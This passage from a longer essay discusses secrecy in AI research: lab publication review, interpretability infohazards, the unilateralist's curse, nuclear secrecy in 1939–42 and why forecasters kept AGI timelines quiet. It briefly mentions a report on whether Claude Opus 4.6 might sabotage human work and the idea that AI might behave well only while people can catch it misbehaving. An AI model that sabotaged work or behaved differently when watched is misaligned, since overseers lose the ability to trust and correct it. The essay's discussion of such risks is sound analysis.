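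By 2026, Anthropic was selling its most capable models while publishing a good deal about their dangers. Its 2026 scaling policy committed it to Risk Reports, which explain how a model might cause harm, what precautions the company has taken and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. That February, it also published a report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage human work. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for doing AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

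The company still redacts parts of the Risk Reports, including details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with. Hiding a training method might delay AGI, but hiding a partner's name is unlikely to, so at least some of the redactions must have another purpose.

### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

Interpretability is research on how neural networks work inside. It might let people see whether a model has a hidden aim, which would be very useful for alignment, but it might also show engineers what limits a model's capabilities. None of these organisations' rules makes it easy to tell in advance which use will matter more.

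Soares had often praised interpretability in public, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) he urged researchers to stop publishing their findings if they came to understand AI well enough to make it significantly more capable. He guessed that they were not close to this yet, and that closing the field too early would stunt its growth. He thought that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with openly published capabilities research. But he expected that if interpretability ever succeeded enough to matter, it would produce serious capability improvements before it saved anyone. He wanted researchers at different organisations to form a network, share findings freely within it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

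People worried that interpretability research could speed up AI development already had an example. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each word in a text with the others, so doubling the text's length roughly quadruples the computation. In December 2022, a paper introduced H3, a design that could replace attention and needs only slightly more than twice the computation when the text doubles in length. According to the forum post *Interpretability externalities case study*, H3's inventors said they were inspired by Anthropic's research on "induction heads", parts of a model that notice a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. A later design, Hyena, built on H3 and drew on the same research.

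Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much. Other inventors had credited interpretability for their ideas before, but as far as he knew none of those ideas had contributed to the best models. Clever designs tend to lose their advantage as models get bigger. He did not conclude that everything was safe to publish. So few capability advances last that the lack of harm so far is weak evidence of safety, and an advance that did last could have a very large effect.

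In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) proposed judging each result by how much it would help alignment compared with capabilities. A basic discovery about how networks learn is risky because it might lead to better designs or training methods. A tool for detecting whether a model has learned a particular concept is usually safer, and another example of an already understood mechanism is safer still. They suggested sharing the riskiest results only with a few trusted people, in a private document. Researchers could post safer work on LessWrong, where many readers care about alignment, or present it at academic conferences, where most of the audience is more interested in capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan advised anyone unsure to ask a more senior researcher, and told beginners not to worry much about their first project.

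Judging each piece of research separately is more practical than treating a whole field as safe or dangerous, but researchers still have to predict how other people will use their work. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that a few discoveries probably have most of the impact, so someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has learned little about whether a major one is safe. One commenter thought such predictions were nearly hopeless, because understanding a network better helps people both align it and improve it. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which applies to both nuclear reactors and bombs, and thought people might learn what an insight about networks was good for only years after its publication.

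Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, and commenters drew opposite conclusions from this. Some said that interpretability papers improved the balance between the two, because they helped a tiny field grow and added almost nothing to a huge one. Others said that a published finding would mostly help capabilities, because so many more people were looking for ways to use it. One reply to this second group was that capabilities might be easier because there are many ways to improve them, in which case one more would not help much, while alignment researchers have so few promising methods that a single good one might help them enormously. This reply is strong when a paper offers both sides a new method, but weak when the paper removes an obstacle that was holding back every capabilities team.

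The harm done by secrecy also depends on how interpretability makes progress. If it needs one brilliant insight, a small closed network might find it. But one of Soares's critics compared it to the development of cars and guns, which improved because people used them and made thousands of small changes. If interpretability is like that, it needs software that ordinary programmers use, complain about and fix, and Soares's network would clearly be a poor way to develop it. In five years' time, the critic would rather have capabilities that are, say, six months further ahead and tools that let everyone look inside their models than have neither.

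Companies also have reasons to want interpretability besides preventing a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that it could help where the law requires an explanation for a decision, and could help scientists understand an AI model's predictions about DNA and proteins. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability researchers felt pressure to help the rest of the company with capabilities. One suspected that they wanted to impress colleagues who were excited by capabilities, and another thought they had almost complete freedom, but both were guessing. If such a team withheld a finding, outsiders would also have to guess why.

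### Publication review at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published less than it used to. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that, to stop competitors from benefiting, the laboratory had made its internal review stricter and delayed some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI by six months. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

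The six-month delay keeps capability ideas from rival companies for a while, whatever DeepMind's motive was, so somebody who feared AGI might have asked for it too. But the *Financial Times* also reported that the new rules made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products. Safety researchers need to know about those weaknesses, so hiding them along with the training methods may slow alignment as well as capabilities.

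The stricter review may also have driven some researchers away from DeepMind. Zeki, a data company, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But DeepMind was also building more products, and rivals were offering its staff large sums, so secrecy explains at most part of the decline.

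Former employees described something similar at OpenAI. One told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of the comments he saw from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, not whether it was correct. He said this affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may not let them publish. Another former researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than about its disadvantages.

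Other reports suggest that OpenAI filters bad news. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relayed a *Wired* story that the company had grown more guarded about publishing negative economic findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left because of it. Saunders wrote in *What OpenAI Stopped Studying* that OpenAI had begun research on five politically awkward subjects and released none of it. He said Chris Lehane, who runs the company's public policy, had a rule against publicising a problem without also offering a solution. Gizmodo and Saunders were repeating other people's reporting, and Transformer's witness was anonymous, so the details may be wrong. But in all of these accounts, OpenAI held back findings because they were embarrassing.

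Withholding bad news is better evidence of a company's motives than withholding a paper on faster training. A company that stays silent for safety reasons has little reason to hide an estimate of job losses, which would not help anyone build AGI. Conjecture said explicitly that its secrecy policy did not cover embarrassing information. Anthropic's admission that it could no longer easily rule out a dangerous capability is also some evidence in its favour, since a company that cared only about its image would probably have kept quiet.

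This test doesn't help with the passages Anthropic removes from its Risk Reports. A redacted paragraph about training might contain a dangerous capability idea, a valuable trade secret or both. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review the reports, and if it shows them the redacted passages, they may be able to tell which of these a passage contains.

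## Does withholding an idea delay its discovery?

MIRI and Conjecture withheld ideas to gain time. An idea stays secret only until somebody leaks it or another group thinks of it independently, so withholding it can gain at most the time until then.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a faster way to train AI models and tells nobody. Five other groups are working on similar problems, and each has an independent 20% chance of finding the method in any given year. Each group has an 80% chance of missing it in a year, so the chance that all five miss it for two years is 0.8^10, or about 11%. There is an even chance that at least one group finds it within about seven and a half months. If there were only one other group, the chance of it missing the method for two years would be 64%.

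The calculation assumes that the groups search independently and that their chances stay the same from year to year. Groups that read the same papers tend to get stuck on the same problems, so a secret may last longer than calculated. But an idea gets easier to find as related work advances. The calculation also counts the secret as lost once a second group has it, although that group may keep it quiet too. And delaying one idea by six months delays AGI by six months only if the lack of that idea was holding AGI back. If companies are mainly waiting for more computers, the delay to AGI may be close to zero.

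Ideas differ enormously in how quickly other people find them. Chain of thought means getting a language model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. Paul Christiano noted in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that several people found it independently within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. If any one of these people had kept quiet, the discovery would have been delayed by almost nothing.

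In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objects to treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. She gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. The example supports her view that even very valuable technologies can move slowly. It is weaker evidence that secrecy delays discovery, because Fleming published his observation and other scientists still didn't follow it up for years.

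### The unilateralist's curse

When several people know an idea, any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this makes harmful releases too likely even if everyone means well. Suppose ten researchers know the faster training method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is worthwhile. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Conjecture used the same arithmetic for accidental leaks, but here the researcher publishes deliberately, believing it will help.

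The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value often wins. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. Similarly, someone considering publication should ask how good the idea would look if everyone else who knew it had decided against publishing. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which people's estimates of a release's value are typically off by 1 in either direction. If four people can release the idea, each should do so only if they estimate its value at 1 or more, rather than anything above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously, so the curse does not affect everyone equally.

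People could also hold a majority vote or talk it over, but talking is awkward when explaining the idea might itself be dangerous. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards release, though few groups would accept that rule.

The 65% figure assumes that the ten researchers make their mistakes independently. If they trained together and read the same forums, they will probably make many of the same mistakes, and if they always agreed, the chance of release would be only 10%. The figure also assumes that publication is harmful. If publication would be beneficial, it helps that only one of the ten has to recognize this.

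Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record may support acting alone. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against Bostrom and colleagues, who had suggested that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential that some extra boldness did them good.

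The unilateralist's curse matters less when many outsiders are close to the same idea, because one of them would soon find it anyway. It is most dangerous when several people know something that nobody else is likely to discover for years.

### The physicists' secret

People in AI safety often look to the physicists who tried to keep nuclear research from Nazi Germany. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In January 1939 he learned that other scientists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and a bomb might be possible.

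According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, only two teams were then looking for these neutrons in the right way. One was at Columbia University in New York, where Szilárd and Enrico Fermi worked, and the other was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. Both had found them by the middle of March. If either team had kept quiet on its own, it would have gained a few weeks at most.

Szilárd wanted both to keep quiet. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but he later agreed to follow the majority, and Columbia asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilárd and his friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went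 along with it, though he doubted it would work.

Joliot-Curie refused because he believed in open science and did not expect everyone to keep to the agreement. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also thought that private copies would reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American news report had led his team to think the main result was already public. In April he published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

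One refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as in the unilateralist's curse. But actors in that model think only of the common good, and Joliot-Curie did not. His team's doubts about an atomic bomb were also reasonable given the designs known at the time. Better diplomacy might have helped too. Szilárd had written in February that he might send a cable, and when none came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea.

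American physicists tried again in 1940, with more success. As German troops overran France, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to his committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on the subject, helped by the fact that one editor's office handled nearly all important American physics papers. Szilárd had already persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. Shortly afterwards, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route because they had not seen its connection to fission.

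### Did secrecy mislead Germany?

The strongest evidence that secrecy worked concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A nuclear reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague at Columbia eventually persuaded him. The following January, Walther Bothe tested graphite in Germany and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

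Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They calculate that Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained too much boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. By February 1942 the German army knew that the sample had been impure, but thought it practically impossible to make anything purer. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, and Germany had stopped receiving American supplies in January 1940. It also badly needed coke of all kinds to make steel. The Americans succeeded partly because they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

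If German physicists had seen Fermi's result, they could have learned almost a year earlier that impurities, not carbon itself, made their graphite absorb too many neutrons. The result could not have given them better coke, but they would still have had time to look for other sources. Fermi's measurement for carbon was 3.0 millibarns (a unit of how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons), while Bothe's figure for pure carbon was 7.5. The modern value is about 3.2. Park and colleagues found that Fermi came so close partly by luck, since his method had errors of its own, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Even with his result, the Germans would have been unlikely to build a graphite reactor in time, because they were short of materials.

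The graphite work also shows that secrecy does little to stop two capable groups from reaching the same idea. In January 1941, Fermi and Bothe each burned graphite and tested the ash, within two weeks of each other. Both found less than half the impurities they should have. Szilárd in America and Hanle in Germany then both suggested that boron was escaping as the graphite burned.

Grace studied the episode for MIRI, looking for lessons about AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusion that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. But they may not have made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that the campaign had "a modest amount of success". He thought its most important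 result was the first serious system for reviewing physics papers for security, which developed into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. The people who built that system expected it to be temporary, but much of the secrecy outlasted the war by decades.

### What the missing papers revealed

By 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, had noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. The army released him for nuclear research in 1943.

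The evidence that American secrecy started the Soviet bomb project is thin. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flyorov's letter, and Soviet intelligence had its own information about the Western programme. Still, Flyorov had correctly inferred from the absence of papers that the programme existed. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) wrote that the biggest secret was that a bomb was possible, and that Hiroshima revealed it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, with help from spies.

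Flyorov noticed the gap because physicists had previously published so much. Few people outside AI safety would notice if a small nonprofit like MIRI kept its research private, but competitors might well notice if Google DeepMind suddenly stopped publishing on one promising method. A large company would reveal less by continuing to publish harmless papers on the same subject.

Nuclear secrets also differ from AI secrets in what else a rival needs to use them. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that secrecy has rarely decided which countries get the bomb, because written information is of little use without skilled people, factories and materials. The best argument for nuclear secrecy is that it allows more time for diplomacy, which he found plausible but hard to prove. He contrasted nuclear weapons with computer viruses, whose written code is already the finished technology. A faster method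 of training AI falls between the two, since a company with a large data centre might be able to use it within days, while somebody with a laptop could do very little with it. Secrecy about AI therefore matters most when it keeps a method from the few companies with large data centres, which are also the most likely to discover it themselves.

Grace has suggested that AI researchers could copy Szilárd's arrangement. A journal would check each result and record who found it first but withhold the details, and participants might receive funding. Szilárd wanted to pay young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. AI researchers also have reputations to build, and they can post papers online without an editor's approval.

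### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano's 2023 essay is about a different kind of information, what existing models can and cannot do. He encouraged ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, to publish more of its findings. The group was studying language model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Detailed test results might attract investors to these agents or show engineers how to improve them.

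One writer guessed that the benefits of sharing information about what AI models can do were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI, though he called this a wild guess. Companies that underestimate their own models will take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to evidence that AI can do dangerous things. Engineers who use the models every day already know roughly what the models can do, so outsiders learn the most from published tests.

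Christiano also thought that speeding up agents would do less harm than people feared. If companies spend billions on bigger models and only millions on agents, they leave many easy improvements unmade. People call this build-up an overhang, and AI could improve very suddenly when companies later spend more on agents. Making some of the improvements now leaves fewer for later, so Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day now would slow it by half a day in future. He also guessed that a day would be worth twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study. On those figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now.

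The result depends heavily on the guesses. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates ranging from 0 to 0.9 of a day regained for each day of acceleration. If 0.1 of a day were regained, each day of acceleration would be equivalent to losing 0.8 of a day. He did not recommend speeding up agents on purpose.

His argument is a much weaker reason to publish a faster training method, because governments would learn almost nothing from it about how dangerous AI had become. But the point about overhangs still applies. If many researchers withhold easy improvements, somebody may eventually make them all at once.

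Christiano agreed that small groups should not defy the consensus about risk, and believed that most AI safety researchers agreed with him. Open Philanthropy soon tested a similar belief. Before it offered grants for measuring what language models could do, one of its staff asked 47 senior people in the field whether this would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. The survey resembled the majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues had recommended. One critic argued that people who relied on grants may have been reluctant to object, because an influential funder had chosen the respondents and could see their names. But such reluctance probably can't explain a margin of 25 to one.

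### Deciding alone

Most researchers have no committee or survey to consult, and must decide for themselves whether an idea is too dangerous to share. Critics complain that withholding ideas stifles alignment research, because people cannot correct or build on work they have not seen. Believing that one's idea is dangerous can also be flattering, when most ideas make little difference. One critic argued that fear leads people to take seriously a long and uncertain chain of events by which their paper might hasten AGI, but to dismiss equally uncertain benefits.

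A former Conjecture researcher proposed a much stricter standard for calling an idea an infohazard. It requires strong evidence that the idea improves capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference and works on real systems at scale. The idea must also be new to the field and have no particular use for safety.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought this would miss the most important cases. If AGI requires a fundamentally new approach, early versions will perform worse than existing AI, just as the first rockets would look useless in a world that already had good aeroplanes. An idea could therefore be an important step towards AGI long before anyone could show that it worked. Byrnes also thought it mattered who proposed an idea. Obscure people propose new routes to AGI all the time and are ignored, but a famous scientist with the same idea might start a new line of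 research.

He argued that researchers often lose little by waiting. If an idea is correct and necessary for AGI, somebody else will publish it sooner or later. Until then, researchers can think about it privately and work on something else, and once it is public they can discuss it freely. If the idea is wrong, they lose nothing by keeping quiet.

Withholding an idea works best for someone with plenty of other useful work to do, but it makes alignment researchers wait as long as capabilities researchers. If others will find the idea next month, silence achieves little and does little harm. If they will take ten years, silence could delay AGI considerably, but it could also hold up alignment work for a decade. The choice then depends on how much the idea would help alignment and how much it would help capabilities, which is usually the hardest thing to know. Byrnes decides case by case, and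 says he finds this stressful and never knows whether he has decided correctly.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which probably makes ideas harder to keep from other groups. If these systems let each of the five groups in the earlier example search ten times as fast, there would be an even chance that somebody found the training method within about three weeks, instead of seven and a half months. The speed-up would be smaller if the groups already had plenty of ideas and were waiting for computers to test them.

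The groups would also be less independent if they all used similar models. If one model readily produces an idea, the others probably will too, but an idea that none of them produces might stay secret for a long time. A researcher could get a rough indication of whether others will find a method by giving a public model the problem without the solution and seeing whether it suggests the same method. If it does, there is little point in withholding the method.

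Inside a company, however, secrets may become easier to keep. A company can monitor its AI workers closely and erase their memories, so fewer people need to know. If two people know a harmful idea instead of ten, and each still has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance of release drops from 65% to 19%. Fewer people would also be able to warn the public if the company was doing something dangerous.

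A company that kept an idea secret would slow its competitors but could go on using the idea to build AGI. An independent researcher who keeps the same idea quiet withholds it from every company, though perhaps only for a few weeks.

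## Why did people worried about AGI avoid saying that it might be near?

If a researcher explains that AGI is near because combining two existing techniques would produce it, she also publishes an idea for how to build AGI. One LessWrong user therefore suggested that people publish their estimates and say how much these rested on reasons they would not share. Others kept their estimates quiet, mostly because they feared how the public, investors and governments would react.

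### Evidence that people held back

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked anyone who knew Open Philanthropy well to correct his account of what it had believed about AI. One person remembered a 2018 talk hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded that the audience keep this confidential. They feared that if they spoke openly, other people would learn that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. The respondent could not name the hosts, and thought this confidentiality had a lot to do with what Open Philanthropy signalled about its beliefs at the time.

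A LessWrong exchange from 2019 describes a similar silence while it was still going on. Riceissa, a forum user, had heard from at least two sources that MIRI's leaders had very short timelines and thought disaster likely, and asked whether this was true. One reply recalled "something of a hush" about timelines that began around the time of an AI conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Its writer said that many well-informed people at Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had explicitly recommended not sharing information about timelines. The writer worried that much of the community was following frightened leaders who would not give their reasons.

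Some private estimates from that period have since become public. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described an exercise with FHI staff in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers had begun to argue that AGI might be only five years away. Without seeing the others' curves, each participant drew a curve of the probability that AGI would have arrived by each year. The eight curves passed 50% in 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Another commenter had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than the estimate in its best-known report on the subject.

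That report, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, estimated when the world would get transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives its conclusions as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra invited comments from forum readers but asked them not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", for example by posting the main charts on Facebook or Twitter. Her reasons were that the draft might contain errors and did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. These are ordinary reasons to be careful with a draft, and anyone could read the full report through a public link. Her request fits the worry from the 2018 talk that a short version would teach people the wrong lesson, but it is weak evidence that she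 had the same worry.

Open Philanthropy published a second report, by Tom Davidson, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Davidson took into account that AI would speed up AI research, and his timelines were significantly shorter than Cotra's. A researcher who had watched the team at work didn't believe, as a cynic might, that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines became respectable. He argued that a badly run organisation could not have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy and polished a long report in two months. Someone who had helped build the report's model added that the basic argument was in place by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results, and a nearly final version existed well before ChatGPT.

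These replies make it very unlikely that ChatGPT prompted the report. The report was published some time after it was nearly final, but Open Philanthropy's reports usually went through a slow round of expert review, which could easily explain the delay.

The same researcher had once worked at an academic centre that Open Philanthropy funded. He asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their opinion, and they declined because they did not want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. This frustrated him. To him it must have looked much like the silence at the 2018 talk, although the motive was different.

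People had other reasons to be quiet. One guess in the 2019 reply was that much of the silence came from companies such as DeepMind, which made visitors sign nondisclosure agreements and required staff to get permission before blogging about AI. Yudkowsky thought that before ChatGPT, anyone who admitted to short timelines risked contemptuous looks and lower status.

All this evidence is anecdotal. It consists of one person's memory of a talk, a few forum comments, and accounts such as that of Taylor, whose colleagues discouraged her from publishing a forecast. Nobody counted how many people kept their timelines to themselves.

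Many people in the community also spoke openly. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, wrote publicly in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In March 2016 Yudkowsky said he seemed to be planning for AGI in 8 to 40 years, and MIRI later announced that its researchers had shortened their timelines. In 2017 FHI helped write a report for Finland's foreign ministry, which cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Riceissa had read MIRI's public statements and replied that they did not sound like what people were saying in private. The norm probably existed, but not everyone followed it, and it applied more to how worried people were than to whether AGI might come within a few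 decades.

### Warnings may recruit competitors

The hosts of the 2018 talk argued that people who fear AGI should avoid telling the world that it is near. They reasoned that people understand "AI will be powerful" more easily than "AI will be dangerous", and that some of those who understand only the first will try to build AI, or want their country to.

Karnofsky described how this happens in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), a post on his blog Cold Takes. Someone who wants a friend to worry about AI begins with how powerful it could soon be, because the friend won't care about the dangers unless AI is going to matter in their lifetime. That part is easy to understand, and the friend accepts it before the dangers have been properly explained. The friend then concludes that the right people had better build AI first, and goes to help them.

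The friend has adopted what Karnofsky calls the competition frame, in which the main question is who builds powerful AI. Karnofsky wanted more people to adopt the caution frame, in which everybody may lose if anybody builds it carelessly. He saw merit in both frames but expected people to overrate competition. He worried most about national security officials, whose work trains them to stay ahead of other countries and who pay less attention to dangers that threaten every country.

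He therefore sorted messages by what a listener was likely to do after hearing them.

| Message | Karnofsky's view |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming, perhaps soon | Risky by itself, because listeners may rush to build it first |
| AI is dangerous, with no explanation of how | Risky by itself, because "dangerous" suggests "powerful", and listeners may relax once the simplest problems seem solved |
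| Misaligned AI would threaten everyone, including the people who built it | Helpful, because winning the race would not protect the winner |
| AI might behave well only while people can catch it misbehaving | Helpful, because reassuring tests could be misleading |
| Developers should show that a powerful system is safe before deploying it | Helpful, because developers would have to prove safety |
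| Alignment research is good for society | Helpful, because more people may respect the work or take it up |
| Companies and governments may need to act in unusual ways | Helpful, because ordinary commercial incentives will not produce enough caution |
| The world is not ready for this | Helpful, because it encourages care instead of excitement |

Karnofsky had taken precautions of this kind in his earlier series of essays, which argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He put "century" in the title because he expected such a long period to bore the people he least wanted to excite. He raised the danger of misaligned AI in two essays before discussing how soon transformative AI might come, and he ended the series with a warning against rushing into action. He accepted invitations to podcasts but did not seek them, since people who came looking for the argument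 seemed more likely to hear all of it. He was not sure he had struck the right balance.

The best objection to silence is that people need to hear the risky message before they can understand the helpful ones. Few people will spend their careers on alignment, or support restrictions on AI companies, if they think AGI is generations away. Karnofsky accepted this. He thought that if nobody had tried to raise awareness, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been preparing for it. He judged that this would have been worse than what actually happened.

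If worried people say nothing, the companies selling AI will still tell the public that it is powerful, but the public will hear less about the dangers. This objection to silence has become much stronger since ChatGPT. In 2018, a respected adviser who said that AGI was near might have told a government or an investor something new, but today most governments and investors have heard it many times.

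The argument also depends on who hears a warning. One that makes a thousand readers more cautious but inspires one billionaire to start an AI company may do more harm than good. Karnofsky said he had seen several significant cases of people reacting like the friend in his story, but that he shouldn't give examples. His readers had to take the central evidence on trust. Whether public warnings in fact led to more competitors is a separate historical question.

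### Failed predictions may cost credibility

Someone can reject the first argument and still worry about looking foolish. If experts warn that AGI will arrive within a few years and it does not, the public will remember the mistake and pay less attention to the next warning, which may be the one that matters most if AGI arrives later. By this reasoning, people should avoid predicting that AGI is near, or at least avoid naming a date.

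A note of caution on the EA Forum applied this argument to the wave of publicity about AI risk in June 2023. It said that AI able to threaten human survival was probably more than ten years away, and warned that the publicity might have been too successful too soon. In that case, by 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would "look a bit silly". Politicians who had risked their reputations for the cause would be embarrassed, and fewer leaders would be willing to listen when the dangerous period might be just beginning.

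The author wanted campaigners to speak up, but to say that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive and that it could easily take more than a decade. They could still argue for starting now, because it might come sooner and the problems would take a long time to solve. He also advised them to cooperate with critics of AI's present harms, who in five years might look like the ones who had been right.

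One commenter replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be impressive in 2033, so people would see that it was becoming more important and few would accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf. The author called this a strong counterargument. Another commenter was less reassured, because people who benefit every day from a harmless-looking product may conclude that the pessimists were wrong about it.

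In his 2025 thread, Yudkowsky raised the same worry about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published that year in which AI research becomes automated and leads to superintelligence by the end of 2027. He said that the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. He had not complained earlier because he did not expect complaining to make any difference. One of the scenario's creators replied that they had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have made a mistake.

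Others defended the title. One commenter argued that people who believe timelines are short should say so loudly, so that everyone can see if they are wrong. Another thought that nobody would hold the title against its authors if AI was clearly not an ordinary technology by the end of 2027. A member of the team pointed out that they had never confidently predicted AGI in 2027, but had chosen the year that seemed roughly the most likely. Somebody might give AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, and still think it 80% likely to arrive after 2027. The team explained this on its website, but many more people will have seen the title than the explanation.

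Refusing to name a date doesn't entirely solve the problem. Yudkowsky had long told people to stop trading timelines, and said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew. A critic replied that he had implied a date anyway. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. The critic admitted that both remarks were partly jokes, but took them to mean that Yudkowsky expected disaster between 2028 and 2030. If no such disaster has happened by 2031, people will probably quote the bet more often than they quote him saying he didn't know.

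Giving a cautious probability has its own risks. Yudkowsky compared Open Philanthropy, which had given a 10% estimate, to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship. Just as people start listening to someone shouting about lifeboats, the passenger announces that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of sinking by next week. His estimate encourages people to stay where they are, which is dangerous if the ship really is sinking. The comparison assumes that Yudkowsky knows the ship is sinking, which was what he and Open Philanthropy disagreed about.

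### How the forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts provide a partial test of the credibility argument. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened by October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally happened within six to 18 months.

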